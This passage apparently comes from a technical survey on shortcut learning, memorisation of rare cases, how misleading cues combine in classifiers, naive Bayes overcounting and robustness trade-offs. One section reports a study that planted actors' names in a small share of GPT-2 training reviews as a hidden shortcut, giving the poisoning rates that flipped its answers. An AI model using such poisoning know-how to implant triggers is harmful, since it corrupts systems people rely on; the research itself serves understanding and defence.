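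Feldman calculates how much error a learner adds by not fitting examples of rare types. He considers 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, meaning that the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% belong to types that appear only once. With ten possible labels, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and text supported the theory.

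This argument for memorisation depends on how the rare types relate to the common ones. Feldman mainly considers problems where a learner cannot predict the label of a rare type from the rest of the data. A stacked case can be different. If evidence adds up, data on ordinary patients with two or three warning signs provide information about a patient with eight, and a model that memorises the eight-sign patient has missed a rule it could have learned. But if the stacked cases share something unusual that ordinary cases do not reveal, the model can do no better than memorise them, and each memorised case helps with others only to the extent that they resemble it.

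### When a richer rule is worth its cost

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate how much data a network needs before it switches from a simple rule to a more complex one. The paper treats learning as a form of compression, in which a sender transmits the labels of a training set to a recipient who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule for predicting the labels, then adds the information needed to recover the actual labels from the rule's predictions. For each label, this added information takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the rule gives to the correct label. A label therefore takes almost no extra bits when the rule confidently predicts it, and many when the rule is confidently wrong.

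The best rule is the one that minimises

model cost + N × excess data cost

Describing a rule takes a fixed number of bits, regardless of the number of training examples, N. Using the rule to encode the labels takes extra bits beyond what the true probabilities would require, and the total excess is the average per label multiplied by N. Minimizing the sum of these two quantities therefore favors simple rules when N is small and more accurate rules as N grows.

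For example, suppose colour predicts the label 75% of the time and shape predicts it perfectly. Each label then takes 0.81 bits to encode with the colour rule and none with the shape rule. If the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the colour rule needs fewer bits in total up to about 1,230 examples, and the shape rule needs fewer after that.

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In one version of the task, the digit's colour matched the label 75% of the time and its shape was always reliable. With more training data, the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape, as the theory predicts.

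In another version, the shape matched the label only 85% of the time. The colour identified the label perfectly, but only in combination with a strip of pixels at the edge of the image, which showed whether the colour code was reversed, as it was in half of the images. To use the strip, the network had to memorise 100 different patterns. As the training set grew, the networks switched from the shape to the colour and strip. This rule was more accurate on the training data but would be useless on images from elsewhere, so more data does not always lead a network to a more robust rule.

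To estimate how hard a rule is to learn, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data where only the relevant cue was informative and added up the extra loss during learning. When they then varied the reliability of the cues and the number of strip patterns, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

That is a strong result for small networks on artificial data. However, the estimates of description length come from the same kind of network whose behaviour they predict. The experiment therefore shows that how fast networks learn each cue alone predicts which cue they will use when both are available, but not that networks minimise description length in general. The theory also compares rules that share no cues, such as one that uses only colour and one that uses only shape. The real networks moved gradually from one rule to the other, and a model that goes from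 using two cues to using eight would normally keep the original two.

Marty and colleagues do not work out what their formula implies for rare cases, but a further step gives a rough rule. Suppose a richer rule improves predictions only on rare cases. It then pays for itself when

N × (share of rare cases) × (bits saved per rare case) > extra model cost

If the richer rule takes 10,000 extra bits to encode and saves one bit per rare case, it needs 10,000 rare cases to make up the difference. That requires 100,000 training examples when rare cases make up 10% of the data, and about 6 million, a size typical of collections gathered from the web, when they make up 0.16%. With fewer rare cases, encoding each one separately takes fewer bits, which is the compression equivalent of memorising it.

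Correcting an error can save more than one bit per case. In the hospital example, a model that predicts a 9% risk when the true risk is 95% uses about 3 extra bits on each such patient. Correcting that error would offset the length of the same 10,000-bit rule after about 2 million patients in total.

A richer rule may also help slightly on common cases, and these small gains can add up to more than the gains on rare cases. If the rule saves one bit on each rare case and 0.01 bits on each common case, the required dataset shrinks from about 6 million examples to under 900,000, and about 86% of the bits saved come from common cases. A model may therefore learn to handle stacked cases mostly from small improvements on common ones, provided the extra cues make some difference there.

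### More combinations than examples

Every extra yes-or-no cue doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten cues have 1,024 combinations, twenty have about a million, and thirty have about a billion. A training set the size of Waterbirds cannot contain even 0.5% of the combinations of twenty cues. If a model has to learn the answer to each combination separately, adding a few more rare examples barely helps.

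A model doesn't have to see every combination of cues if their effects are additive. With twenty cues, an additive rule has twenty weights and a constant, and those 21 numbers determine the answer for all million or so combinations. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that such a model can learn even from rare cues it has seen only once. In the paper's linear setting, cues occur independently and most training examples contain at most one rare cue. Once the model knows the effects of the common cues, it can attribute the rest of the answer to the rare one. The paper proves that for a new input with t rare cues, each of which appeared once in training, the average squared error is at most about σ²t, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training answers. This holds even if no two of those cues appeared together in training.

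Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in networks trained to add up the digits in three images, where the digit 9 was rare in training. A network that processed each image separately and then combined the results could handle combinations absent from its training data, while one that processed all three images as a single input did much worse. In another test, they added handwritten characters that each appeared only once. Networks that memorised these characters and could combine them did well on new inputs with two such characters, but networks prevented from memorising by a strong penalty on their weights did much worse.

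Memorisation can therefore help a model handle rare combinations if the model stores the correction in the rare cue itself, where it is available for new inputs, but not if it stores the correction in accidental details. A model in the linear setting has little opportunity to store corrections in accidental details, because its inputs contain almost only meaningful cues.

Correlated cues make the model harder to correct. If eight cues always appear together in training, a model could predict correctly when all eight are present but fail when any five of them appear without the others.

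### Totals beyond the training range

Even with an additive rule, the model must still learn how the answer depends on the total. Suppose a hospital's training data contains only patients with two or three warning signs. The following rules give the same answers for all of these patients.

| Rule | Risk with 2 signs | Risk with 3 signs | Predicted risk with 8 signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sign adds 1 to the log-odds | 4.7% | 12% | 95% |
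| Each sign adds 7.2 percentage points to the risk | 4.7% | 12% | 48% |
| Signs after the third add nothing | 4.7% | 12% | 12% |

All three rules have the same training loss, so no amount of further data on patients with two or three signs can distinguish them. Any of them could be correct. For instance, the rule in the last row would be correct if the later signs were copies of the first three. Data on patients with four signs would narrow the choice, but a rule that levels off after four signs would still fit.

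The model's prediction for eight signs therefore depends on its form. A model that adds the signs on the log-odds scale predicts 95%. A decision tree splits patients into groups and gives everyone in a group the same prediction. Splitting above three signs would not improve its fit to the training data, so it predicts 12%.

A network with ReLU neurons can represent all of these possibilities on the log-odds scale, since its output can change slope wherever a neuron switches on. But a neuron that switches on only above three signs outputs zero for every patient in the training data, and its gradient is also zero. Unless a penalty shrinks its weights, they stay at their random starting values, which then partly determine the network's output for patients with more than three signs.

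Small errors also grow with distance from the data. Suppose a model uses the correct additive form but underestimates the effect of each sign by 0.2 in log-odds. If it is accurate at the average of 2.5 signs, its log-odds for a patient with eight signs are too low by 5.5 × 0.2 = 1.1, and it predicts a risk of 87% instead of 95%. This error is much smaller than the one in the bottom row of the table, so the form of the model matters more here than the precision of its weights.

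### Rare cues that models do learn

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, found that models can learn shortcuts that appear in a tiny fraction of the training data, so rarity alone does not keep models from learning. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify 24,862 extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They placed one actor's name in a small number of positive reviews and another's in a small number of negative ones. They then tested whether swapping names in new reviews changed the model's answers.

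The table shows accuracy on negative reviews, averaged over four training runs with different actors.

| Share of training reviews with the name | Accuracy with original name | Accuracy with the name linked to positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| 0.03% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| 0.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| 0.3% | 69.9% | 33.4% |
| 1% | 76.8% | 3.6% |

At 0.1%, accuracy fell by about 15 points in two of the four runs and by less than one point in the other two. At 0.3%, or 72 reviews, the name reversed many of the model's answers. At 1%, the model followed the name almost every time. The stacked cases in the earlier example make up 0.16% of the data, so they are within the range where a model can begin to learn a rare pattern.

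One explanation is that a rule based on a name takes very few bits to specify. The pay-off inequality gives a rough check. GPT-2 divides text into words and word fragments from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. A rule that links a two-part name to a label then takes about 33 bits. The model classified about 77% of the original reviews correctly. If its confidence matched its accuracy, it needed about 0.78 bits to encode each label, and using the name could save nearly all of that. The rule would save as many bits as it takes to specify after about 42 reviews containing the name, or 0.17% of the training set.

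This falls between the frequency where the effect was uneven and the frequency where it was strong in every run. Such close agreement is partly luck, since some names have more than two parts and GPT-2 does not literally encode rules this way. But the rule would still take hundreds of times fewer bits than the 10,000-bit rule above, so it is not surprising that a model learns it from far fewer examples.

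Evidence from inside the network also suggests that the shortcut was simple. Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of its effect to a few attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text. Switching off those heads reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6.

The cue's simplicity may not be the whole explanation. GPT-2 still got roughly a quarter of the original reviews wrong, so the ordinary cues had not removed most of the error and gradient starvation would have been weak. Eshuijs and colleagues varied how rare the name was but not how complex the cue was. Marty and colleagues varied complexity and found that networks needed more data to start using the strip when it had more patterns, but every image in that experiment had a strip. The two results are compatible, but neither experiment varied rarity and complexity together.

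If the number of bits needed to specify a rule matters this much, some stacked cases should be fairly easy to learn. Suppose the eight cues are single words. Specifying each word takes about 16 bits, and a rough weight for it might take another 5, so the whole additive rule takes about 170 bits. If the rule saves one bit per stacked case, it needs about 170 such cases, or roughly 105,000 training examples at a share of 0.16%, compared with 6 million for the 10,000-bit rule. On this account, under-response should be most persistent when the missing cues are hard to detect. For example, an animal's shape is harder to detect than the grass behind it.

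## Controlled experiments on which cues networks use and what happens when several mislead

The theory predicts that a network will rely on whichever cues are strongest, most common or easiest to detect. Ordinary photographs are a poor test of this because nobody knows how reliable each cue in them is. Researchers therefore build datasets in which they choose the cues and set how often each one matches the label, then change the cues one at a time or together.

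### Two cues that predict the label equally well

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built a set of 100,000 images called Trifeature. Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. To make two cues redundant, they selected images so that, for instance, every triangle was red and every trapezoid was orange. Shape and colour then predicted the label equally well, and texture was irrelevant. A second version paired shape with texture instead.

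After training a network on these images, they froze it and recorded the output of one of its inner layers for each image. They then fitted a linear classifier to predict the shape, colour or texture from that output. The more accurately the classifier predicts a cue, the more decodable that cue is from the layer.

One cue of each pair always ended up much more decodable than the other. In both standard image networks that Hermann and Lampinen tested, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape was more decodable than texture. The less decodable cue was sometimes harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. Gradient starvation can explain why training fails to strengthen a redundant cue, but here training also removed information that the untrained network had passed on.

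The three cues had the same ranking before training, when the networks' weights were random. Colour was the most decodable, followed by shape and then texture. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, chance determines which of several evenly matched cues a network learns, but these three were not evenly matched.

Decodability shows what information survives in a network, but a cue can be decodable from a layer and have no effect on the answer. Comparing whole layers can lead to the opposite error, missing a cue that the network does use. When Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both an easy cue and a hard one, its internal representation looked very similar to that of a network trained on the easy cue alone.

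Hermann and Lampinen also tested how a cue's ease and reliability affect whether a network uses it. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. The first half carried a cue that a single linear layer can extract, and the second half carried one that requires an exclusive-or, a comparison of two values in which neither is informative alone. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the reliability of the easy cue from 50% to 100%. If the easy cue is less than 90% reliable and the two err independently, the best rule follows the hard cue whenever they disagree. In some cases the network instead suppressed the hard cue in favour of the easier, less reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen note that Shah and colleagues, in concurrent work, observed a similar preference for simple cues over more reliable difficult ones.

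The networks in that experiment were trained on only 256 examples. Marty and colleagues found that networks can move from a simple rule to a richer one as the training set grows, so the preference might weaken with more data.

The images also affect which cue is easy. Networks trained on the Trifeature dataset favoured shape over texture. Earlier work cited by Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified objects more by texture than by shape, whereas people rely more on shape. A ranking of cues from one dataset therefore may not hold for another.

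### How far each cue moves the answer

Changing a cue and measuring how much the output moves shows more directly how much a network uses that cue. Alavi did this with the cat and dog photographs described earlier, in which each of four artificial marks independently matches the label 95% of the time. For each mark, Alavi switched it from matching the label to contradicting it, kept the other three matching, and recorded how far the network's log-odds moved.

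An ideal model would treat the four marks alike. Each adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to the log-odds of the label it indicates, so switching it should move the log-odds by twice that, or 5.89. The table compares this with the average shifts over five training runs. For the middle column, Alavi randomised the other three marks during training, so only one mark predicted the label.

| Mark | Change when all four marks predict the label | Change when only this mark does | Ideal change |
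|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 7.52 | 6.00 | 5.89 |
| Border | 7.37 | 5.82 | 5.89 |
| Faint grating | 3.56 | 6.05 | 5.89 |
| Colour tint | 3.56 | 3.14 | 5.89 |

When all four marks were available, the patch and the border each had about twice as much influence on the network as the grating or the tint. The network still used all four on average, so the imbalance was milder than the extreme cases that the theory of gradient starvation allows for. The grating and the tint seem to have had less influence for different reasons. The network could use the grating fully when it was the only informative mark, which suggests that the other marks displaced it. The tint was weak even on its own, perhaps because it was hard to detect.

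Small differences between these figures mean little, because the scale of the log-odds varies from one training run to another. In one of the five runs, the network barely used the grating, and without that run the grating's average would be about 4.4. The displacement was also irregular. When Alavi randomised only the tint, the response to the grating was 5.74, close to the ideal.

Alavi had first tried a tint and a grating twice as strong. The marks were then more evenly matched, and the results varied between runs. In one run, switching the grating moved the log-odds by 2.2, while switching any of the other marks moved them by 13 to 16. In another, switching each of the four marks moved them by 17 to 19. This resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's account of evenly matched cues.

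When Alavi replaced a cat with a dog, or the reverse, but kept all the marks that suited the original animal, the network's answer followed the marks every time. Yet a network trained with all four marks randomised reached about 73% accuracy from the animal alone. The animal is the least reliable cue in small, blurry photographs, so it makes sense to give it less weight than any of the marks, but not to ignore it.

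### UrbanCars

The cues never conflict in Trifeature. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li (2022) used the UrbanCars pictures mentioned earlier to study cues that do conflict. The task is to classify a car as urban or country by its body type. The shortcuts are the background (a city or countryside scene) and the nearby object (such as a road sign or a farm animal).

In the appendix to the published version, Li (2023) reports 4,000 training images for each of the two classes. Each of the two shortcuts matches the car type in 95% of images, so if they vary independently, both mislead in only 20 of the 8,000 images.

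The balanced test set contains 125 images for each of the eight combinations of car, background and object, so researchers can measure accuracy on the rare combinations. The main measure is average accuracy across the combinations, weighted by how common each is in training. Three "gaps" are the drops in accuracy from that figure when the background, the object, or both are misleading.

Alavi rebuilt the dataset and trained a standard network on it three times, starting from a version already trained on ImageNet. Accuracy on the training mix was 98.5%, and the gaps were 8.3, 10.1 and 61.4 percentage points. The table shows the corresponding accuracies.

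| Background | Object | Share of training images | Number of images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 7,220 | 99.6% |
| Misleads | Matches | 4.75% | 380 | 90.2% |
| Matches | Misleads | 4.75% | 380 | 88.4% |
| Misleads | Misleads | 0.25% | 20 | 37.1% |

The 99.6% in the first row is calculated from the other figures, since the 98.5% average includes all four rows. The original experiment showed a similar pattern. Alavi quotes Li's results as 97.6% accuracy on the training mix, 82.3% when only the background was misleading, 86.4% when only the object was, and 28.4% when both were.

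The 37.1% in the bottom row is the average of two equally sized combinations, one for each kind of car. One is the worst of the eight combinations, at 20%, so the other must have been at about 54%. The network therefore leaned towards one of the two answers when both shortcuts misled it, although the classes were equally common in training. The bottom row has 250 test images, so chance in the choice of images could easily move the 37.1% by about three points in either direction.

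### Why two misleading cues cost far more than twice as much as one

Compared with pictures where both shortcuts match, a misleading background lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points and a misleading object lowered it by 11.2. When both were misleading, accuracy was less than half the roughly 79% expected if the two losses simply added up.

Accuracy can drop sharply when the background and an object both mislead, even if the network doesn't respond more strongly to the pair (such as "a countryside scene with a cow") than to its parts combined. A picture counts as correct if its margin is above zero. When only the background misleads, many pictures lose most of their margin but still count as correct. The misleading object then takes away a similar amount, which pushes many of them below zero.

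A rough calculation can check whether this is enough. Adding the losses on the log-odds scale is one way to do it. An accuracy of 99.6% has log-odds of +5.6. The background lowers this to +2.2 and the object lowers it to +2.0, which are losses of 3.4 and 3.6. Subtracting both from +5.6 gives −1.4, or an accuracy of about 20%. On this scale the observed 37.1% is better than the two separate losses would predict. (Starting from the 98.5% average would give 52%, but that average already includes pictures with misleading cues.)

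These log-odds describe how often the network is correct across a group of pictures, not the network's own log-odds for one picture. Using them this way assumes a particular distribution of margins across pictures, and a normal distribution is equally reasonable. Under a normal distribution, the average margin must be 2.69 standard deviations above zero for 99.6% of pictures to have margins above zero. A misleading background lowers the average to 1.29, and a misleading object lowers it to 1.20. Subtracting both losses from 2.69 gives −0.20, which corresponds to 42% accuracy.

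So the observed 37.1% lies between two predictions that both assume no interaction. The same is true of Li's original figures and of another experiment by Alavi, which used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the photographs, and a photo agency's watermark matched it in 90%. Alavi tried three versions of the watermark, with one training run each.

| Experiment | Neither misleads | Background misleads | Other cue misleads | Both, predicted | Both, observed |
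|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars, Alavi | 99.6% | 90.2% | 88.4% | 20–42% | 37.1% |
| UrbanCars, Li | 99.2% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 19–35% | 28.4% |
| Birds, faint watermark | 99.4% | 89.6% | 98.7% | 80–83% | 80.6% |
| Birds, clearer watermark | 99.6% | 91.7% | 97.9% | 67–78% | 72.8% |
| Birds, clearest watermark | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.4% | 63–75% | 67.3% |

All five results fall within the predicted range, so an interaction isn't needed to explain them. A modest one could still be present, because the results come from only two datasets and the ranges for UrbanCars are wide.

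The last row also shows that testing cues separately can make a harmful one look harmless. The clearest watermark causes a drop of only 2.2 points when it is the only misleading cue, but a further drop of 24.6 points when the background is already misleading.

### Adding up the effects picture by picture

Accuracies can't show whether the cues interact, because they depend on the unknown spread of the margins. Alavi's four-mark experiment avoids this problem because researchers can show the same photograph with every combination of marks and measure directly how each mark changes that photograph's margin.

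For each photograph, Alavi measured how much the margin fell when each mark alone was wrong. To predict accuracy for a combination of wrong marks, Alavi added up their falls, subtracted the total from the margin with all marks matching, and counted the photographs whose result was above zero. Across 880 comparisons, covering many trained networks and every combination of two or more wrong marks, the predicted accuracy was off by one percentage point on average, and by 16 points at most. The predictions accounted for 99.6% of the variance in the observed accuracies.

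The prediction was much less reliable when Alavi used each mark's average effect instead of its effect on the individual photograph. The typical error rose to 2.9 points, and the largest to 69.8. The marks' combined effect on a photograph is therefore close to the sum of their separate effects, but those effects differ from one photograph to another.

The averages still help explain why some combinations are worse than others. Switching all four marks moves the log-odds by about 22. If the animal has no effect on the output and the network has no bias towards either answer, the margin is about +11 when all the marks match and −11 when all are wrong. A wrong patch alone lowers the margin to +3.5, so the answer stays right. Adding a wrong border lowers it to −3.9, and the answer changes. A wrong tint and grating together lower it only to +3.9, so the answer stays right.

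An ideal model would weight the marks equally, so any two wrong marks would cancel the two right ones and the prediction would depend on the animal. The trained network puts most of its weight on the patch and the border, so when both are wrong, they can mislead it regardless of the animal and the other marks.

Li found that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, and named the paper after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Additive effects also explain this finding. In Alavi's bird experiment, training with randomised backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark misled, because the network stopped using the matching background, which had helped to outweigh the watermark.

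When several cues support the same answer, they can hide a network's reliance on each one. Alavi extended the cat and dog photographs to eight marks and tested the network's reliance on each mark by changing it and checking whether the answer changed. In three of five runs, this test found nothing because the other seven marks kept the answer the same. A test that measured the change in the margin found all eight. A network can therefore give the same answer when any one cue is changed and still fail when several cues mislead.

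Experiments have tested the additive rule this closely only with artificial marks on small photographs. Marks in separate places, or spread thinly across a picture, are unlikely to interact, but natural cues might. For example, snow and a dark shape together may suggest a wolf when neither would alone.

### When the misleading cues point to different answers

*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that at first seems to contradict UrbanCars. A model trained with several shortcuts tends to perform worse than the best model trained with just one of them, but no worse than the worst.

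One experiment used ImageNet-9, a set of photographs sorted into nine classes, to make five versions of a training set. One version showed only the objects. The others added backgrounds, watermarks, both, or backgrounds with two watermarks. The models trained on these versions were then tested on images with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both. The model trained on objects alone did well overall. Of the other four, the model trained with only backgrounds added did worst, the one with only watermarks added did best, and the two with both fell in between.

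This result compares different models, each trained on different cues, whereas the UrbanCars figures come from the same trained networks, tested as more of their cues become misleading. Both results can be true, because adding a second shortcut to the training set might make a network rely less on the first, but two misleading shortcuts could still hurt its performance more than one.

The number of classes also matters. UrbanCars has two, so if the background and the object are both misleading, they must favor the same wrong class. With nine classes, two misleading cues usually favor different ones. For example, a photograph of a dog might have a background typical of fish and a watermark typical of birds. If the dog's shape adds 5 to the score for "dog", the background adds 4 to "fish", and the watermark adds 3 to "bird", then "dog" still has the highest score. If the background and watermark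 both suggested "fish", that class would score 7 and win.

Zhao and colleagues drew the misleading background from a random class and the misleading watermark from a random wrong class. If they made the two choices independently, both cues supported the same wrong class in only about one image in nine, so most of their test images with two random cues were not stacked cases, in which the misleading cues agree.

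That explains why a second misleading cue need not do much harm, but not why the model trained with both shortcuts did better than the one trained with backgrounds alone. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the watermark reducing the model's reliance on the background. Alavi's bird experiment gives this explanation little support. Making the watermark clearer more than doubled its effect on the log-odds, from 1.2 to 2.6, but the background's effect barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.3. Accuracy when both cues were misleading fell from 80.6% to 67.3%.

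A single training run for each watermark is weak evidence, and the network and images were different. Zhao and colleagues state their finding as an assumption based on one set of experiments and use it to motivate a training method. The finding does not establish that extra shortcuts generally protect a model.

### Cues that go wrong together

In both UrbanCars and the four-mark photographs, each cue misleads independently of the others once the label is fixed. This is a simplification, because real cues often mislead for the same reason. For example, a city car driven to a farm is likely to have a field behind it and a cow beside it.

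When cues tend to mislead together, the dangerous case becomes more common, but the cues' agreement also becomes weaker evidence. Suppose the background and the object each still mislead in 5% of pictures, but both mislead in 2.5% of them instead of 0.25%. Both then match the car in 92.5% of pictures, so their agreement is worth ln(92.5/2.5) = 3.6, compared with 5.9 if their errors were independent. The car's shape was worth 4.6 in the earlier example of a simplified car classifier, which is less than 5.9 but more than 3.6, so an ideal model would now follow the shape and get the picture right.

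If the two cues' errors coincided, the training set would contain about 200 pictures in which both cues mislead, instead of 20. A network that learned from these pictures would rely less on the pair. A network that learned a separate weight for each cue would not, and would overcount their combined evidence. A version of UrbanCars that kept each cue correct 95% of the time and varied only how often both mislead together could distinguish the two kinds of network.

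The rarity of these cases can also make it hard to choose between models. UrbanCars provides a balanced set of 1,000 images for validation, the stage at which researchers compare versions of a model and choose one. If that set had the same mix as the training set, both shortcuts would mislead in only two or three images. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) deliberately used little data and kept the same misleading correlation in the training and validation sets. They found that they could not reliably choose between models or tune their settings with so few rare-group examples. They studied one shortcut at a time, so their results are evidence about how hard such failures are to detect, not about how the effects of several shortcuts combine.

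### Right answers that depend on a total

All of these experiments on conflicting cues test for misdirection. The right answer is the type of car, bird or animal, and it stays the same however many other cues agree with it, so these designs would be unlikely to reveal a different error, under-response.

One reason is that the cues in the training data often agree on the right answer and rarely agree on the wrong one. Both shortcuts match the label in 90% of UrbanCars training images, and all four marks match it in 81% of the cat and dog photographs. The network therefore has many examples from which to learn the right output when every cue is present. In the four-mark experiment, the changes in log-odds add up to 22.0, compared with an ideal total of 23.6. The network gives too much weight to two marks and too little to the other two, and the errors nearly cancel when all four agree.

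They might not cancel if high counts were rare. Zhou and colleagues' digit-adding task comes closer to this situation because its answer is a total. But the rare element was the digit 9, which can appear in a sum of any size, rather than many cues occurring together.

A direct test could use the same artificial marks with a different rule for the labels. Each image would contain between zero and eight marks, and each additional mark would raise the log-odds of a positive label by one. Researchers would train separate networks on datasets in which different fractions of images, such as 10%, 1% or 0.1%, had six or more marks, then test them on equal numbers of images with each count. A network that under-responds would give probabilities that are too low for images with many marks. Making some marks harder to see would test whether rarity does more damage when the missing cues are hard to detect,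 as the description-length calculations suggest.

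## Models that add up many weak cues

Using more cues would fix under-response, but adding up many cues causes other errors. If the cues overlap, a model can count the same evidence more than once. If one disturbance shifts all the cues slightly in the same direction, the total can change enough to reverse the answer.

### Counting the same evidence k times

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that uses every cue it has. To choose between two classes, it starts with the odds given by how common each class is, then multiplies by one ratio per cue:

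odds = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k

Each r is the cue's frequency in the first class divided by its frequency in the second. If a word appears in 30% of fraudulent emails and 10% of genuine ones, r is 3, and finding the word triples the odds of fraud. Multiplying these ratios is correct if the cues are independent within each class. Naive Bayes is called naive because it multiplies them even when the cues are not independent.

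Each cue adds ln r to the log-odds. If k cues are copies of one another, they should still add only ln r in total, but naive Bayes adds ln r for each copy, for a total of k·ln r.

Suppose two classes are equally common and a cue points to the right one 75% of the time, so r is 3. The last column of the table gives the average number of bits needed to encode the correct label, as in the compression theory described earlier; encoding a fair coin flip takes 1 bit.

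| Copies of the cue | Confidence | Accuracy | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 90% | 75% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 75% | 1.60 |
| 8 | 99.98% | 75% | 3.17 |

Accuracy stays the same because multiplying the log-odds by k doesn't change their sign, but the probabilities end up much worse than a coin flip's. Domingos and Pazzani (1996), in *Beyond Independence*, noted that a model can choose the right class even when its probability estimates contain large errors.

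Copies of a cue can change the answer when other evidence disagrees with them. Suppose cue A is right 75% of the time and an independent cue B is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the odds should be 4 to 3 in favour of B. If A appears twice, naive Bayes gives odds of 9 to 4 in favour of A. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, entirely because of the 35% of cases where A and B disagree. When A, its copy and B all agree, the answer doesn't change, but the confidence rises from 92% to 97%.

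When many correlated cues agree, overcounting them often distorts the probability without changing the answer. The main exception is a rare class, where the overcounted evidence can outweigh the low starting odds, as it did with the hospital's eight copied alarms.

### How well naive Bayes does in practice

In *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, Domingos and Pazzani (1997) compared naive Bayes with three more sophisticated methods on 28 datasets. Naive Bayes had the highest average accuracy, at 79.1%. C4.5, a widely used program for building decision trees, averaged 77.2% and was less accurate than naive Bayes on 19 of the 28 datasets.

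Some of the cues in these datasets depended on each other. Domingos and Pazzani measured the dependence between pairs of cues within each class, on a scale where 0 means none. In a dataset on labour negotiations, the average pair scored 0.47, yet naive Bayes was more accurate than C4.5 (91.3% to 78.1%). In a dataset of chess endgames, the average was only 0.015, but naive Bayes was less accurate (88.0% to 99.2%), possibly because it adds up a separate contribution from each cue and so can't represent a rule in which the meaning of one piece's position depends on another's.

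It can, however, represent a rule under which the answer is yes only if every cue is present. Domingos and Pazzani proved that naive Bayes gives the best possible answers for such rules, although its probabilities can be far off, this time by being too low. Take eight independent cues, each present half the time, so that one input in 256 has all eight. The answer for that input is certainly yes, but naive Bayes gives yes a probability of only 51%. Because it treats the cues as independent among the "no" cases, it assigns some probability to "no" cases with all eight cues, although none exist. Each cue is present in 49.8% of the "no" cases. If that frequency were 50.1% for every cue in a small training sample, naive Bayes would wrongly answer no when all eight cues are present.

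Rennie, Shih and colleagues argue in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* that the method's severe assumptions make it fast but worsen its results on text, and they propose simple corrections. Different words in a document can carry the same evidence. "Hong" and "Kong" nearly always occur together, for example, but naive Bayes counts them as two separate clues to the document's topic.

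Whole documents can be copies too. Suppose four news reports support a claim that starts at even odds, and each report alone would triple the odds. If the reporters worked independently, the claim has a probability of 98.8%. If the other three copied the first, it has a probability of 75%. A tester can show a language model (a network trained to predict text) both sets of reports, with the copying made clear, and ask for a probability each time. The model is overcounting if it answers about 99% both times and under-responding if it answers about 75% both times.

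### One fairly reliable cue and ten thousand weak ones

Most neural networks avoid the simplest form of overcounting because all their weights are trained together, so identical cues split the weight that one of them would get alone. The total stays correct as long as the relationships between cues don't change. It can be badly wrong when cues whose errors were independent in training all err in the same direction.

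*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a model in which this happens. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One cue equals y with probability p, for example 95%. Each of d weak cues equals ηy plus its own standard normal noise, where η is small.

Averaging the weak cues keeps the signal ηy but shrinks the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1/√d. The sign of the average therefore matches the label with probability

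Φ(η√d)

where Φ is the normal probability used earlier for the ten correlated cues. If someone shifts every weak cue by an amount s towards the wrong answer, this becomes

Φ((η − s)√d)

A shift of 2η lowers the accuracy to Φ(−η√d), so the average is wrong as often as it used to be right. The table shows the effect for 10,000 weak cues with η = 0.03.

| Shift of every weak cue | Accuracy of one weak cue | Accuracy of the average |
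|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% | 99.87% |
| 0.01 | 50.8% | 97.7% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.06 | 48.8% | 0.13% |

A shift of 0.06 hardly affects any single cue, because each cue's noise has a standard deviation of 1. It ruins the average only because all the shifts are in the same direction. If each cue moved by 0.06 in a random direction, the shifts would mostly cancel, and the average would still be right about 99.9% of the time.

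Including the more reliable cue doesn't help much. The ideal model for the unshifted data gives that cue ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 in log-odds, while the weak cues together typically contribute 18. This model is right 99.95% of the time on ordinary inputs but only 0.6% of the time after a shift of 0.06. It is also extremely confident in its wrong answers, with typical log-odds of about 15. The model fails this way even though every weight is exactly right for the training data.

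Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the problem in this setting. If a classifier has an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under a shift of 2η is at most

δ × p/(1 − p)

When p = 95%, a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19% of shifted ones. If it is right on 96% of ordinary inputs, the limit rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the fairly reliable cue is right on 95% of both kinds of input.

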